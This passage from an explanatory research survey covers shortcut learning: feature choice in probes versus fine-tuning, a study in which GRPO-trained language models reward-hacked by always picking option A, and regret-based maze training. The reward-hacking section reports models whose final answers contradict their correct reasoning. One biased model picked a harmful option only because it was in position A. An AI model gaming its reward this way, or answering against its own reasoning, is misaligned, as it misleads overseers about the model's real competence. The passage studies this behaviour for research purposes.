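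The formula also implies that reversing the correlation should not change the winner, because (u − v)·(u + v) has the same value. This was almost always true for probes but sometimes false for fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model learned mood when confident passages were happy and hedged ones were sad, but it learned confidence when the pairing was reversed. Reversal also changed the winner between sycophancy and hedging. The researchers could not find what determines when reversal has this effect.

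Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually shifts fine-tuning towards that feature, and in the 27-billion-parameter model this worked even for lying. This is another departure from the linear picture, and one that developers can use. The instruction barely affected probes, apparently because it changes the model's answer without much changing how the model represents the passage.

The researchers also added decoupled examples with labels that followed the weaker feature. The number of these examples mattered, not their share of the data. This agrees with least squares, where only decoupled examples provide information about the difference between the weights. In theory, adding an entire third combination should make a maximum-margin classifier on two features classify the fourth correctly. In practice, it corrected the classifier's answers on the fourth combination in 69% of cases.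 It usually failed when the spurious feature was much stronger, and most of the failures involved behaviours such as lying.

A person designed the experiments, but AI tools carried out most of them, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers think there is about an 80% chance that the overall story is correct, and that more likely than not at least one conclusion is wrong. The main doubt is about the passages, which one language model wrote and another checked. The result for probes is the easiest to trust because a short calculation predicts it.

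### A reward that is always correct

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a language-model version of CoinRun. They turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and made A the correct option in all 1,266 training questions, so always choosing A earned the same reward as solving the problems. They trained a control group of models on the same questions with the options shuffled. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with shuffled options, on which always choosing A would score about 25%.

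The models were trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average. After training on shuffled options, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 67% and chose A 33% of the time. After biased training, it scored 26% and chose A 99% of the time. For Llama 3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, and the rate of choosing A rose from 26% to 94%.

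The linear model doesn't determine which of two collinear features training will select, and in this test the result differed between language models. Most of the smaller ones adopted the shortcut, but the larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy and seldom used it. Size alone doesn't explain this, because Llama 3.1-8B is larger than Qwen2.5-7B and its accuracy still collapsed.

The order of training may have favoured the shortcut. Models first learned to answer with a single letter, then to give the letter followed by reasoning, and finally to reason before answering. Always choosing A increases reward more for a model that can't work through a problem before answering. Once the model always chooses A, every sampled answer earns the same reward for correctness, so that reward gives GRPO no signal to change the model. Similarly, the weight vector in a linear model stays wherever it first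 fits the data.

After biased training, the model sometimes still did the maths correctly but chose the wrong option. In one example, it worked out that one juice box costs $2 more than another, which was option D, but answered A. Mishra and colleagues counted these cases with a strict check for the correct number at the end of the reasoning and, separately, with a language model that judged whether the reasoning supported the correct answer. The table gives these cases as a share of all test answers.

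| Model | Shuffled training (strict / judge) | Biased training | Biased, then shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2% / 11% | 29% / 43% | 18% / 25% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% / 6% | 19% / 66% | 0% / 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2% / 4% | 4% / 10% | 0% / 1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2% / 3% | 2% / 5% | 0% / 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.5% / 2% | 16% / 29% | 1% / 11% |

The two measures differ widely for Qwen2.5-3B, so the exact rates are uncertain, but both rose sharply in the models that collapsed. This resembles the Waterbirds network that recognised the birds but gave the background too much weight in the final sum. The reward depended on the chosen option and the format of the answer, so nothing in training required the reasoning and the answer to agree.

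The preference for option A also appeared on other subjects. On 50 questions about topics such as biology and formal logic, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 72–80% of the time after biased training, compared with 24–32% after shuffled training. Mishra and colleagues also asked models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. When killing was option A, the biased Qwen2.5-1.5B chose it in 84% of 50 samples. When killing was option B, the model never chose it. The model was therefore choosing by position rather than content, although this was a single prompt and most larger models almost never chose the harmful option in either position.

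Shuffled questions are decoupled inputs, so further training on them should remove the shortcut. Mishra and colleagues trained the biased models for 200 more steps on shuffled maths questions. Some models returned almost to normal on maths, while others still chose A too often. On the other subjects, two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A about 84% of the time, and two Llama 3.2-3B runs chose it 76% and 72% of the time.

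The habit's persistence on other subjects is harder to explain with a linear model. Suppose a model has one weight for "option A" and another for "option A on a maths question". Both features are present whenever the model chooses A in maths, so biased training raises the two weights equally and shuffled training lowers them equally. Removing the habit in maths would then remove it everywhere. Where a model recovered on maths but kept the habit on other subjects, the extra training must have changed something more specific to maths than the original training did. Testing a repaired model only on the kind of data that repaired it would miss the remaining habit.

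### Levels that separate the goals

Decoupled inputs may already be in the training data but be too rare to affect what the model learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that training can then fail to rule out the wrong goal. They also tested a method that searches for levels where the goals conflict and trains on them more often.

The method relies on *regret*, the difference between the best reward achievable on a level and the reward the agent gets. An adversary picks the levels on which the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. Suppose an agent with the wrong goal loses the whole reward of 1 on the 1% of levels where the two goals conflict. An adversary that picks only those levels raises the average regret from 0.01 to 1, so pursuing the wrong goal is no longer close to optimal on the training levels. Regret is a better criterion than low reward, which could lead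 the adversary to fill training with levels that no agent can solve.

The guarantee has a short proof. An agent that can see which level it is on could in principle play every level perfectly and have no regret. If training reduces the agent's regret to at most ε on the worst possible choice of levels, its regret is also at most ε on any other mixture of levels, including the one it meets after training. The proof assumes that the adversary can produce the relevant levels and that the reward is correct on them.

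Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran three maze experiments in which a mouse collects rewards. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so an agent can learn the wrong goal of going to the corner. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese is nearly always on a dish. In Keys and Chests, the mouse needs keys to open chests, and training levels nearly always have fewer keys than chests, so an agent can learn to value keys for their own sake.

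When levels were drawn from a fixed mixture, agents learned the wrong goal in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests unless conflicting levels made up around 10% of training. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough. A noise-free linear model needs only one decoupled example, so these thresholds indicate how large a share of conflicting levels real training can include while agents still learn the wrong goal. In the earlier CoinRun experiment, 2% was enough, but nobody had tried smaller shares.

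The regret-based methods generally needed far fewer conflicting levels. One of them, PLR⊥, keeps a store of the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. Another, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method succeeded with 1% conflicting levels, and some succeeded with fewer. ACCEL with an exact calculation of regret did well in all three mazes at every non-zero share of conflicting levels tested, down to one in 100,000. When the original mixture had no conflicting levels, ACCEL could succeed only if its edits could create them. Otherwise the two goals remain collinear on every level the adversary can choose, so its choices cannot separate them.

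Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best achievable reward. A maze solver can compute this for mazes, but most real tasks have no equivalent. The practical alternative is to use the highest reward the agent has achieved on the level. This worked less well, and in Keys and Chests it made ACCEL worse than training on the fixed mixture. Conflicting levels there have few chests, so an agent seldom earns a high reward on them by chance. The estimate of the best achievable reward is then too low, which makes the estimated regret too small, and the adversary skips the levels that would have corrected the agent.
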